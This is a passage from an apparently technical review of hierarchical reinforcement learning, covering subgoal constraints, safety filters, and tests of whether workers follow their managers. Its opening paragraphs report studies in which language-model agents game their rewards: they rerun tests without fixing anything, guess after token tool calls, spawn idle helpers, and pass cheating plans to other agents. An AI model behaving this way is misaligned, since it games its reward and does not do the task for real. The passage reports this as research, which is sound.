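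There is little direct evidence that workers game their subgoals in learned hierarchies. Dietterich's door example is only an illustration in a small maze, although his looping subtasks come from mistakes he found easy to make in practice. Hafner and colleagues designed Director's reward to stop the worker from meeting goals too easily near the origin of the latent space, but they didn't report measuring that behaviour. The timing experiments come closest to direct evidence, since HAC got worse at tasks as its worker got faster. But the explanation for this rests mostly on comparing success rates with and without timed subgoals, and HiTS, which uses timed subgoals, also differs from HAC in its worker's reward and its manager's costs.

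Outside this kind of hierarchy, researchers have documented many more cases, which they usually call reward hacking. Most of the recent ones involve language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks by writing text and running commands. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that some agents satisfy a required procedure without using it, such as by calling a search tool and then guessing the answer. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives agents credit for intermediate steps, including repeated attempts to fix a problem and test again. An agent can earn this credit by running the same test command several times and fixing nothing. To prevent this, the system adds penalties for such patterns. The penalties can only subtract reward, so the agent can't gain reward from them.

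*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that received a bonus for running helpers in parallel and started helpers that did no useful work. The upper layer exploits its own reward in this case, so perfectly obedient helpers would not prevent the problem. The same paper lists helpers that contribute almost nothing but receive an equal share of a common reward. It also describes some systems in which the reward for using a tool depends on how the whole task turns out, which is close to giving a worker some task reward.

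Gaming can also spread from one agent to another through compliance. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training wrote plans for agents that had not, and the second group carried out the plans. A worker that did this would pass every test of obedience, because the fault would lie entirely with the agent that gave the instructions.

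## Restricting the manager's goals and the worker's actions

Dwiel and colleagues' manager performed poorly because the worker could achieve only a small fraction of the subgoals the manager could choose. A designer can respond by giving the manager fewer subgoals to choose from. A designer can also make some actions unavailable to the worker, whatever subgoal the manager sets.

### Subgoals within reach

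HAC's subgoal testing penalizes the manager after the worker misses a subgoal. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduces HRAC, which steers the manager away from such subgoals before it issues them. HRAC discourages any subgoal more than one decision interval (c steps) away, a limit called the adjacency constraint.

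The distance from one state to another is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get there. Straight-line distance would be misleading, because a spot behind a thin wall can be one metre away and still take 30 steps to reach. The distance can also depend on direction, since a robot may drop off a ledge in one step and need 20 to climb back.

A robot that moves one cell per step on an open 40 × 40 grid can reach at most 221 of the 1,600 cells in 10 steps. Restricting the manager's subgoals to reachable cells gives it far fewer commands to explore, and the worker earns reward more often because it practises on subgoals it can complete.

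The best subgoal may be outside this region, but the manager loses nothing if the environment is deterministic and the worker always takes a shortest route. Suppose the best subgoal is 40 steps away and c = 10. After 10 steps the robot will be at some cell m, so the manager can command m instead. The first 10 steps of a shortest route are also a shortest route to m, because a shortcut to m would shorten the whole route. The worker therefore takes the same 10 actions under either command, and the manager collects the same reward. Zhang and colleagues extend this argument to every decision in an episode. (It also requires the worker to break ties consistently. If two routes to m are equally short, the worker might take a different one when m is the subgoal, and collect different rewards on the way.)

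The assumption of a perfect worker matters early in training, when the worker may cover only 60% of each commanded distance. An unrestricted manager can compensate by setting a more distant subgoal. A manager limited to 10 cells cannot do this beyond that limit, so the worker moves at most 6 cells, but the restriction keeps subgoals closer to their literal meaning.

### Learning the distances

HRAC has to learn the distances from experience:

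1. It divides the goal space into cells and keeps a table with a row and a column for every cell the robot has visited. For the ant, whose subgoals are positions on the floor, each cell is 1 × 1.
2. Whenever the robot gets from one cell to another within c steps, HRAC marks that pair as adjacent in the table.
3. A network ψ learns to assign each cell a point in a new space. Training pulls adjacent pairs to within a distance ε of each other and pushes other pairs further apart.
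4. The manager's training loss gains the term η · max(d/c − 1, 0), where d is the distance estimated from ψ and η is a weight.

With c = 10, a subgoal 15 steps away incurs a penalty of 0.5η, and one 8 steps away incurs none. Because ψ is a network, training can also use its gradient to shift a subgoal in the direction that reduces the penalty.

A robot usually wanders, so its travel time between two cells overstates the distance between them. The table corrects for this by combining trips from workers at many stages of training, since a single quick trip is enough to mark two cells as close. But the table for a floor of 100 × 100 cells already covers 100 million pairs, and Zhang and colleagues say larger state spaces would need some form of compression.

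Zhang and colleagues tested HRAC on two grid worlds and three ant tasks, with five runs per method. It matched HIRO in a maze with frequent rewards. In the other four tasks, it learned faster and reached better final performance than HIRO and three other hierarchical methods. A version that received the true distances did about as well as HRAC, so errors in the learned distances had little effect. Training ψ directly on recorded trips, without the table, gave much worse results. A version that gave the manager a negative reward for distant subgoals, as HAC does, also did worse than HRAC. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger guidance a gradient provides.

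*Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) plots the subgoals that the managers chose in the ant maze. HIRO's manager set many of them inside walls, while HRAC's manager kept them closer to places the robot had visited. HRAC also beat HIRO and a flat method on two robot-arm tasks. The arm accepts target movements directly, so these tasks had no learned worker, and the results show only that the restriction helps the manager.

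### When the world is random

In a random environment, the worker can miss the substitute subgoal too. To bound the loss, the 2021 paper replaces each distant subgoal with a random draw from the places where the worker would end up while pursuing it. Suppose a worker sent toward a distant subgoal ends up at A with probability 0.9 and at B with probability 0.1. If a worker sent directly to A or B gets there 90% of the time and otherwise ends up at the other one, the substitute subgoals bring it to A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 instead of 0.9.

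The mismatch between 0.90 and 0.82 determines how much the manager can lose. Writing μ for the largest mismatch over all states and subgoals, the bound simplifies to:

loss ≤ μ c R / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here R is the largest reward per step and γ is the manager's discount per decision. With c = 10, γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound is 50,000μ. No policy can be worth more than 1,000, so the bound is useful only if μ is below 0.02. The paper defines μ as the mismatch at a single final state, but the bound appears to require the sum over all final states, because many small mismatches can add up.

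The bound can also be pessimistic. If the reward is at A, the manager can command A every time and lose nothing. In experiments, adding random noise to the ant's position at every step made little difference to HRAC's final performance in two of the three tasks. The noise had a standard deviation of at most 0.1, which is small compared with the 1 × 1 cells.

### Which layer adapts to the other

HRAC's distances describe what the best policy could do, but a manager has to set subgoals for its current worker. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier methods let one layer dominate. In low-level dominance, the manager adapts to whatever the worker already does, and the agent can get stuck near its starting point. In high-level dominance, the manager sets subgoals that the worker can't meet,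 and the worker learns little from repeated failure.

They classify HIRO as low-level dominance because its relabelling fits the manager's records to the worker. But a manager that were limited to what the worker does would set nearby subgoals. In their plots, HIRO's manager sets distant ones, and Zhang and colleagues found its subgoals inside walls. Relabelling corrects the manager's past records but doesn't limit the subgoals it sets next, so the same system can have both problems.

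Their method, BrHPO, measures how well the two layers fit each other with one number per interval:

ρ = distance to the subgoal at the end / distance to the subgoal at the start

A worker that starts 10 units away and finishes 3 away has ρ = 0.3. One that starts 5 away and finishes 2 away has ρ = 0.4, which is worse even though it finishes closer. Both layers are penalized for a high ρ. The manager's policy update includes a penalty of λ₁ρ, but its value estimates still come from the task reward alone. The worker's reward is reduced by λ₂ρ at every step of the interval.

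Luo and colleagues compared BrHPO with HIRO, three other hierarchical methods and a flat method on four ant tasks and two robot-arm tasks. BrHPO had the highest success rates, averaged over five runs. It also adds little computation, since computing ρ takes only two distances per interval. Training on the ant maze took 12.8 hours, compared with 10.6 for the flat method, 16.7 for HIRO and 31.6 for HIGL, which uses the adjacency constraint.

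The average ρ was 0.22 in the ant maze and 0.33 in Ant Push, so in Push the worker typically finished with about a third of the distance still to go. Luo and colleagues say their method, BrHPO, improves this ratio significantly, but their table gives the ratio only for BrHPO, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

Removing the manager's penalty hurt performance more than removing the worker's. When the weight on the manager's penalty, λ₁, was too small, the manager set goals without regard to what the worker could do. When it was too large, the manager explored less and the system behaved as if the worker dominated.

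Their theorem gives little support for the method, and the experiments are better evidence. The theorem bounds the gap between the learned hierarchy and the best one, and the bound shrinks as ρ does. But with their discount of 0.99 and an interval of 20 steps, the bound is about 65,000 times the largest reward even when ρ is 0 and the worker is perfect, while no policy can be worth more than 100 times that reward.

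### Predictable subgoals

A worker can have a good average ρ and still be erratic. To steer the manager toward predictable subgoals, *S3* trains a mixture density network, which predicts several possible outcomes, each with its own probability and spread. The network learns from records of where the robot started, which subgoal it received and where it was c steps later.

Suppose a robot gets through a narrow doorway half the time. It ends up either 4 metres along the corridor or back at 0, with a variance of 0.25 around each point. The total variance is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, where the 4 comes from the gap between the two outcomes. A subgoal at a nearby junction, which has one likely outcome, might have a variance of only 0.25. A simpler network that predicted only the average outcome would put the robot at 2 metres, where it almost never ends up.

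After each interval, *S3* subtracts a penalty from the manager's reward, equal to β times the variance for the subgoal just used, and adds back the previous penalty. The paper argues that this doesn't change the optimal policy, because these terms cancel over an episode apart from the first and last. That argument depends on the manager crediting each added-back penalty to the decision that incurred it. In the published algorithm, though, the penalty is added back one decision later, and the manager's records contain only the current state and subgoal. The value estimates can't connect the added reward to the earlier choice, so the penalty probably does make the manager prefer predictable subgoals, which would fit the paper's description of its subgoal selection as risk-averse.

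*S3* adds this penalty to HRAC, so comparing the two shows what the penalty contributes. The table gives success rates after 5 million steps, averaged over five runs, with standard errors.

| Task | *S3* | HIRO | HRAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

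Only Ant Fall shows a clear gain. In Push, HRAC's average success rate of 18% equals its standard error, which means that one of the five runs reached 90% and the other four never succeeded. In the maze, where the robot's movements are easy to predict anyway, the penalty made no difference.

In Fall, HRAC's subgoals were scattered, while those of *S3* clustered around the place where the ant crosses the chasm. In Push, the predicted outcomes early in training often fell in the zone from which the ant jams the block, but by 5 million steps they fell outside it. The unpredictable subgoals in Push are mostly the dangerous ones too, because small differences in how the ant meets the block determine whether the route stays open.

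### The price of reliable subgoals

A manager penalized for missed or unpredictable subgoals can avoid the penalty by setting easier ones. Suppose a robot on a track moves at most one unit per step, c is 10, and the task reward is 1 per unit. The worker always reaches a subgoal of +3. Given +10, it covers 8 units half the time and 4 units otherwise, so it never reaches the subgoal but averages 6 units. The table shows when each penalty would make the manager choose +3.

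| Penalty on the manager | Cost of +3 | Cost of +10 | The manager chooses +3 if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than c steps away (HRAC) | 0 | 0 | never |
| Share of the distance left (BrHPO) | 0 | 0.4λ₁ | λ₁ is above 7.5 |
| Variance of the outcome (*S3*) | 0 | 4β | β is above 0.75 |

When the manager switches to goals of +3, compliance rises from 0 to 100% and the robot's progress halves. The worker also stops practising the longer trip, so it may never learn to complete that trip.

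With exact distances, HRAC avoids this because its limit depends on the best possible policy. Its learned distances are more restrictive because they come from trips the worker has already made. If the worker has never covered more than 8 units in 10 steps, the table doesn't mark +10 as adjacent, so HRAC discourages that subgoal until the worker makes a faster trip. The manager can still set subgoals slightly farther away than the worker usually gets, because the table keeps the fastest trips.

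Luo and colleagues' experiments directly show a loss of exploration when λ₁ is large. The results from *S3* are more reassuring, since in Push the worker's final positions moved closer to the subgoals during training instead of shrinking to a cluster around its starting point. *S3* also keeps β small enough for the task reward to outweigh the penalty. This lets the manager keep choosing ambitious subgoals, but a large enough task reward can still make a risky subgoal worthwhile.

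### Penalties and constraints

HRAC's adjacency constraint is also a penalty in practice. Zhang and colleagues began with a strict limit, found it hard to optimise, and replaced it with the term weighted by η. The manager will still choose a distant subgoal if the expected gain exceeds this penalty, whereas a true constraint would rule out that subgoal regardless of the gain.

The difference matters more for the worker, because its actions can cause damage. Suppose a robot loses 5 points for entering an area where people work but gains 8 by taking a shortcut through it. The worker will learn to take the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 100 would teach it to avoid the area, but only after it had entered the area or encountered similar penalties. Random exploration can also take it into the area. If the probability of this is 0.1% per step, it will happen at least once in about a third of 400-step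 episodes.

A constraint can apply from the first step of training, but the designer needs a model that predicts where each action leads. The constraint also has to take effect early. A moving robot needs room to brake, so a rule against crossing a line must restrict the robot's actions before it reaches the line.

Control barrier functions are one way to write such a rule. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and requires h to fall no faster than α times its current value. For a robot whose speed the controller can set directly, h could be its distance from the line. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 metres away, at up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre, and not at all at the line.

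A safety filter based on this rule changes an action only when the action would break the rule. If the worker commands 1.5 m/s towards the line from half a metre away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. It does not change a command of 0.3 m/s, or any movement away from the line.

### A guarantee across two rates

Rosolia and Ames (2020), in *Multi-Rate Control Design Leveraging Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control Policies*, combine a slow planner with a fast controller that uses barrier functions. The planner uses model predictive control, which computes the best commands over a short future horizon, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Each command stays constant until the planner issues the next one. The fast controller adds a correction to the command, at 1,000 updates a second in their simulations.

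At each update, the fast controller looks for the smallest correction that satisfies three conditions:

- The robot's state stays in the safe set.
- The gap between the actual state and the planned one stays in a fixed set E.
- The gap shrinks at a chosen rate.

The controller may never violate the safe set or E constraints, but it may violate the shrinking condition for a penalty. It therefore encourages good tracking and enforces a maximum tracking error. A worker trained only on distance to its subgoal is also encouraged to track well, but its training sets no maximum error.

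Like Stamouli and colleagues' planner, this one has to allow for the gap. It treats the gap as an unknown disturbance that could take any value in E, and issues only commands that keep the robot safe for every value. If the fast controller keeps the gap in E until the planner's next turn, the planner will again find a permissible command, and the same argument applies to the turn after that. Rosolia and Ames use this argument to prove that the system always satisfies its limits on states and actions.

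The theorem covers safety only, so it doesn't show that the robot reaches its goal. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The equations of motion are known, and the controller's action enters them linearly.
- The planner's model is linear.
- The fast controller updates continuously, which 1,000 updates a second only approximate.
- For every safe state with a gap in E, and every command the planner could issue, some correction satisfies the safety and tracking constraints.

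The last assumption resembles HRAC's restriction, because it requires the slow layer to issue only commands that the fast layer can handle. Here, however, the fast layer must be able to handle every command in the planner's permitted range, even those the planner would rarely choose. Rosolia and Ames point out that a set of states with this property can be hard to compute.

Changing the goal during a task can break such a guarantee. *Unified Multi-Rate Control* (Rosolia, Singletary and Ames, 2020) considers a Segway-like robot that searches for science samples on terrain it may not be able to cross. A third, slower layer picks the next area to visit and updates that choice from new observations. When the goal changes, a planner designed for one fixed goal may have no permissible plan for the new one. The paper's planner therefore keeps a fallback based on its latest successful plan, and solves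 at most two planning problems per turn. The safety guarantee needs a further assumption about which nearby states the robot can reach, and the state limits apply only at the planner's time steps.

Both designs bound how far the robot can stray from the plan, but that doesn't ensure that it arrives by a deadline. In control theory, a fixed-time guarantee means that a system reaches a target set within a time limit that holds for every starting state. *Multi-rate Control Design under Input Constraints via Fixed-Time Barrier Functions* (2021) applies this idea to a fast controller under a predictive planner. A deadline of this kind is closer to what a manager needs from a worker.

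### A filter under a learned worker

Rosolia and Ames designed both of their layers rather than learning them, but a safety filter doesn't depend on where the requested action comes from, so a designer could put one between a learned worker and the motors. As long as the model is right and a safe action always exists, the robot would stay in the safe set even with an untrained worker or a badly chosen subgoal. The bound on tracking error would need its own barrier function, as it does in Rosolia and Ames's controller. Forcing the worker to stay close to the plan would also prevent useful deviations, such as going around a door that has just closed.

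The filter would affect what the worker learns. Suppose the worker commands 1.5 m/s near the line and the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. If the replay buffer stores the commanded action, commands of 1.5 and 0.5 m/s have the same result, so the worker doesn't learn to slow down and would be unsafe without the filter. If the buffer stores the executed action, it contains no data for 1.5 m/s near the line, so the worker's value estimate for that speed may stay too high and the worker may keep commanding it. A small penalty each time the filter changes an action would push the worker toward commanding safe actions.

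The manager would also have to learn about the filter. A subgoal on the far side of a forbidden area may look close, but the worker would press against the boundary until the interval ended. HRAC would handle this unchanged, because its table records trips the robot has made. If the filter forces a 40-step detour, no recorded trip reaches the far side in 10 steps, so the table never marks it as adjacent.

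A filter would protect the crate in the corridor only if the designer had included crates in h and the robot could detect them. The advantage over putting the crate in the subgoal is that the designer does this only once, and the rule then holds for every command. If there is no room to go around, the robot stops in front of the crate and misses its subgoal, so the manager has to find another way to get the trolley.

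## Testing whether slow goal-setting shapes behaviour

A safety filter can keep a robot inside its limits even if the manager's goals have no effect on the worker. Researchers usually argue that a manager is useful by showing that the hierarchy scores higher than a flat agent. But that advantage could arise because the manager directs the worker well, or because using a manager during training produced better experience to learn from. In the second case, the trained system might do just as well without a manager.

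### Why the ants learned faster

Nachum, who led the work on HIRO, tried to separate these explanations in a later paper with Tang and colleagues, *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). They trained HIRO, a variant of HIRO with hindsight goals, and an agent with five options that learned from the task reward. In each, the manager decided every 10 steps. The tasks were HIRO's Maze and Push (here AntMaze and AntPush) and two in which the ant had to push a small block to a target (AntBlock and AntBlockMaze). Within 10 million steps, the hierarchies could learn these tasks well, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

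A flat policy that receives the full state can in principle be optimal, so the gap had to come from learning. The paper lists four possible benefits of a hierarchy:

- **Longer steps in training.** Each of the manager's records covers several time steps, so information about rewards travels back faster.
- **Longer steps in exploration.** Random choices that persist take the agent farther. An agent that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from its start. If it keeps each choice for 10 steps, the typical distance is about 32.
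- **Meaningful commands in training.** The value of moving two metres north may be easier to learn than the value of a set of joint torques.
- **Meaningful commands in exploration.** Trying random positions may lead to more useful experience than trying random torques.

The decision interval c affects both training and exploration, so Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO a separate interval for each. In training, all intervals longer than one step worked about equally well, but a one-step interval did badly in AntMaze and AntPush. In exploration, longer intervals tended to help in every task except AntMaze. Even when the manager chose a new subgoal at every step, HIRO often made more progress than a flat agent, so a slow decision rate did not explain most of the gap.

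They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, taking 30% of its training data from the hierarchy's experience and 70% from its own. The shadow agent had to learn directly about joint torques, so it should have fallen behind if the manager's commands themselves made learning easier. It did slightly worse than HIRO in AntMaze and about as well in the other three tasks. It needed multi-step rewards, which add up the rewards from several steps before using a value estimate, and three steps worked best. A flat agent that had multi-step rewards but explored for itself still failed.

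That left exploration, which they tested with two agents that had no learned manager:

- **Explore & Exploit** has two flat policies, one trained on the task reward and the other trained to reach randomly generated positions. Every few steps, the program picks one of them at random, choosing the task policy 80% of the time.
- **Switching Ensemble** has five flat policies, all trained on the task reward. Every few steps, the program picks one at random.

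Both agents performed about as well as the hierarchies, except that Explore & Exploit fell short in AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble in AntPush. Keeping the chosen policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Nachum and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies succeeded on these tasks mainly because they explored better. They add that Jong, Hester and Stone in 2008 also identified exploration as a key benefit of options, and attributed most of the other gains to reusing stored experience.

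A hierarchy can therefore help an agent learn even if the manager isn't needed afterwards. HIRO's manager probably still influenced behaviour, because the worker learns only from its distance to the subgoal and would be unlikely to solve the task without useful subgoals. There is less reason to think this of the options agent, whose sub-policies train on the task reward and could solve the task themselves. The ant experiments also did not measure transfer, the reuse of skills in new tasks, which Klissarov and colleagues expect hierarchies to help with.

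### Noise in the value of a distant goal

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try new actions. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchies still outperform flat agents on long tasks in this setting. Better exploration can't explain this advantage.

Their main example is HIQL, a method for learning to reach any state from any other, which Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, introduced. HIQL learns a value function V(s, g) from a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal g. Ignoring discounting, V(s, g) is minus the number of steps from s to g. Both layers then learn from this one function by imitating the recordings selectively:

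1. The manager learns to propose w, the state that the recording reached k steps later. Each example has the weight exp(β[V(w, g) − V(s, g)]), which is larger if w is closer to the final goal.
2. The worker learns to repeat the recorded action. Each example has the weight exp(β[V(s′, w) − V(s, w)]), which is larger if the action brought the agent closer to w.

With β = 1, an action that brings the agent one step closer to the subgoal gets a weight of about 2.7, while one that takes it a step farther away gets 0.37.

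Suppose a robot on a line is 50 steps from its goal. Stepping toward the goal leads to a value of −49 and stepping away leads to −51. If errors in the value estimate V are typically 10% of its size, each estimate is off by about 5, so the robot can easily choose the wrong direction. A manager compares the states 7 steps ahead and 7 steps behind, whose values of −43 and −57 are much easier to tell apart. The worker compares distances of 6 and 8 steps to the subgoal, where the errors are below 1.

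For a goal T steps away and errors of relative size σ, Park and colleagues derive these probabilities of choosing the wrong direction:

Flat: Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

Hierarchy, at most: Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The hierarchy's two terms are the manager's error and the worker's error. The table shows the results for T = 50 and σ = 0.1.

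| Subgoal distance k | Manager's error | Worker's error | Total, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No subgoal (flat) | – | – | 39% |
| 2 | 28.6% | below 0.1% | 28.6% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 25 | below 0.1% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

The manager faces the same problem as a flat policy if the subgoal is too close, and the worker faces it if the subgoal is too far away. Their errors balance when k is the square root of T. In this model the manager chooses a new subgoal at every step, so it is slow only in that it looks further ahead.

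The formulas assume that value errors at different states are independent, which Park and colleagues say may not hold when a smooth network estimates the values. Neighbouring states would then have similar errors, which largely cancel when the robot compares them. If the value errors one step ahead and one step behind had a correlation of 0.99, the flat policy's error rate in this example would drop from 39% to about 0.3%.

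Another test measured how often trained policies chose the correct action in mazes they had not seen in training. For goals at least 50 steps away, a flat policy was right 47.5% of the time and HIQL 59.9%. A hierarchy whose subgoal was only one step ahead scored 47.2%, so having two layers was not enough by itself to improve accuracy. FeUdal Networks, by contrast, kept much of its advantage when its manager looked only one step ahead.

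The gains on full tasks were larger. In one of the large ant mazes, HIQL reached the goal 88% of the time, compared with 51% for a flat policy. In a still larger maze, HIQL succeeded 53% of the time and the flat policy 22%. HIQL did equally well in the large maze when only a quarter of the recordings included actions. The manager can learn from recordings without actions because it only predicts states, and Park and colleagues believe it learns most of what the system needs this way.

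### Long chains of estimates

If noise in the value function is the problem, more data might reduce it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The four tasks were among the hardest in OGBench, a set of benchmarks for offline goal-reaching, and included steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze and moving a series of cubes with a robot arm.

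None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Their success rates often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. Networks up to 35 times larger, which took 8 days to train, helped on some tasks but did not solve the cubes.

Park and colleagues blame the length of the task, because errors build up along the chain of value estimates. They studied this with a combination lock of up to 4,096 states, where the correct action moves the agent forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the start. One agent updated its estimates from the next state and another from 64 steps ahead. At 4,096 states, the first agent needs a chain of about 4,096 estimates and the second only about 64. Both agents had the same correct values to learn, but the one-step agent's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer.

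Adding up several rewards before using an estimate, as the shadow agent did, also improved results on the large tasks, and it shortens the chain of estimates without a manager. The paper's own method, SHARSA, also shortens the task that each policy has to learn, and the paper reports that it generally scaled best. Part of the benefit of a hierarchy may therefore come from shorter chains of estimates, and part from policies that only have to learn short tasks.

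### Compressing the hierarchy into one policy

Zhou and Kao examined the second part by using the manager's subgoals to judge which actions were good while training a flat policy. This gave the policy HIQL's clearer signal. In a large ant maze, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat policy and 90% for HIQL. The clearer signal accounted for about half of the gap between the ordinary flat policy and HIQL.

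They traced the rest to the data. A recorded action is usually a reasonable way to reach the robot's position 25 steps later, because the robot did get there. It is less often a good way to reach a goal hundreds of steps away or a subgoal that a manager generated. HIQL's worker trains on nearby positions from the recordings, so many of its examples are good.

Their method, SAW, gives these advantages to a single flat policy:

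1. It learns a value function, much as HIQL does.
2. It trains a temporary worker to reach nearby states from the recordings.
3. It trains the final policy, which receives only the state and the final goal, to choose the same actions as the temporary worker.

In the third step, the temporary worker's subgoal is a state w that the recording reached soon afterwards, and the example counts for more if w is closer to the final goal. Suppose the robot is 40 steps from its goal, one recording leads to a state 30 steps away, and another to a state 45 steps away. With a weight of exp(0.3 × steps gained), the first example counts about 90 times as much as the second. A smaller term also rewards actions that bring the robot directly closer to the final goal. After training, SAW uses neither the worker nor subgoals.

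The table shows success rates, in percent, from Zhou and Kao on some OGBench datasets. The second column shows a flat policy that uses the same kind of value function as HIQL, and the third shows the best of the other flat methods in OGBench's original comparison.

| Dataset | Flat, similar values | Best other flat method | HIQL | SAW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, large maze | 16 | 83 | 91 | 90 |
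| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 16 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2 | 24 | 49 | 46 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 3 | 12 | 35 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 53 | 68 | 15 | 72 |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | 1 | 47 | 6 | 10 |

SAW scored higher than HIQL on 14 of the 20 datasets and was never more than 3 points lower on the others. The one-cube result depends on special settings. Without them, SAW scored 32%. Zhou and Kao found that extra network layers helped in the mazes, so flattening probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In the last row, a flat method that learns values differently beat both SAW and HIQL.

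The manager can limit a hierarchy's performance. HIQL's manager has to compress its subgoals, because it failed in the largest mazes when it predicted full states. SAW can use full states because it takes its subgoals from the recordings instead of predicting them, and it got worse when Zhou and Kao gave its temporary worker the same compressed subgoals. However, slow recordings contain only modest subgoals, which limits SAW.

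*Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (Koirala and Fleming, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. Some policies produce an action by starting from random noise and adjusting it in many small steps. Koirala and Fleming train a network to jump to the final action in one step, and extend the idea to skip the subgoal as well. They report that their flat policy beat HIQL on average across OGBench tasks.

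HIQL's manager directs its worker, even though a system without a manager can do the same job. The worker receives the current state and a subgoal but never the final goal, so the subgoal is its only information about where to go. OGBench tests each system on five combinations of start and goal, and a worker that ignored its subgoals could hardly succeed on all five.

### Tests for a trained hierarchy

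An experimenter can learn more by intervening on a trained system than from its task score alone. During the tests, both layers should stop learning and the worker's exploration noise should be off. A simulator makes these tests much easier because it can return the robot to exactly the same state for each comparison.

One test is to put the robot in one state, give the worker two different subgoals in turn, and compare its actions. Suppose the worker goes left with probability 0.9 under one subgoal and 0.2 under the other, and otherwise goes right. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities is 0.7, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). If the actions are continuous, the change in action between subgoals should be large compared with the worker's usual variation under one subgoal.

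A clear difference between the worker's actions under different subgoals shows that the subgoal influences the next action. That influence may not last, since a legged robot can use different torques and still end up in the same place, so the experimenter should also run the worker for c steps under each subgoal and compare where it ends up. The test should use subgoals that the manager actually selects, because a worker may respond strongly to subgoals its manager never selects, and a manager that always selects the same one has no influence in practice.

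An experimenter can freeze the subgoals, holding one for a whole episode as Vezhnevets and colleagues did with FeUdal Networks, or shuffle them, replacing each with one that the manager issued at another time. If shuffling lowers the task score, the system depends on getting the right subgoal at the right time. Otherwise, the worker may be solving the task by itself, or the subgoals may all have much the same effect. Freezing tests only whether the manager needs to change the subgoal during an episode.

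A falling score can also be misleading, since the worker may fail only because it never trained with the replacement subgoal in that state. Drawing replacement subgoals from similar states reduces this problem.

To test whether the worker follows its subgoals, the experimenter can record how much of the distance to the original subgoal remains at the end of each interval, as Luo and colleagues do with their ratio ρ. However, the remaining distance can be small even if the worker ignores the subgoal, for example when it always walks 5 metres forward and the manager usually sets subgoals about 5 metres ahead. The experimenter should therefore also measure the distance from the same end position to subgoals that the manager set on other occasions, or issue subgoals at random from the reachable ones. A compliant worker ends up much closer to the subgoal it was given than to the others.

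One test is to estimate the mutual information between the subgoal and the state c steps later, given the starting state. This is the amount by which knowing the subgoal reduces uncertainty about the later state. If a room has four exits, the four subgoals are equally likely, and each always leads to a different exit, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the worker ignores the subgoal, it is 0.

In a continuous state space, the experimenter can train two networks to predict the later state, giving the subgoal to only one of them, and measure how much more accurate that one is. The subgoals must be random for this test to show influence, because a manager trained like the one in FeUdal Networks can learn to set subgoals in the direction the worker was already going. Those subgoals would predict the later state without causing it.

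The quickest test of whether a manager is needed is to remove it and give the worker the final goal as its subgoal. If success drops, the worker needs the route broken into subgoals. A more thorough test trains a flat policy on the hierarchy's experience, as Nachum and colleagues did with the shadow agent, or compresses the hierarchy into a flat policy, as SAW does. If the flat policy does equally well, the finished system doesn't need a manager. This is weak evidence about how much the manager influences the worker, because HIQL's worker depends on its subgoals and SAW can still replace the whole system.

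### A worker that responds but doesn't comply

Suppose a delivery robot works in a room with an exit on each side. After training, a technician refits its compass a quarter-turn off, so the robot goes east when the worker steers north. The experimenter then issues each subgoal 100 times from the centre of the room, and a ceiling camera records which exit the robot takes.

| Subgoal | Left by north | Left by east | Left by south | Left by west |
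| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North exit | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| East exit | 5 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| South exit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| West exit | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worker passes the influence test easily. Changing the subgoal from north to east changes the distribution of exits by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the subgoal provides about 1.15 of a possible 2 bits of information about the exit. But the robot leaves by the commanded exit in only 20 of the 400 trials, or 5%, compared with 25% for a robot choosing exits at random. The experimenter needs the camera to detect this failure because the robot's own log relies on the faulty compass and would show 85% compliance.

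Shuffling the subgoals would at first raise the score. When the manager sets the exit the task requires as the subgoal, the robot takes that exit 5% of the time, but with random subgoals it would do so 25% of the time. If the manager then continued training on the task reward, it could learn to set west as the subgoal whenever the task required north. The robot would then take the correct exit 85% of the time, even though compliance would still be 5%, and shuffling would lower the score to 25%.

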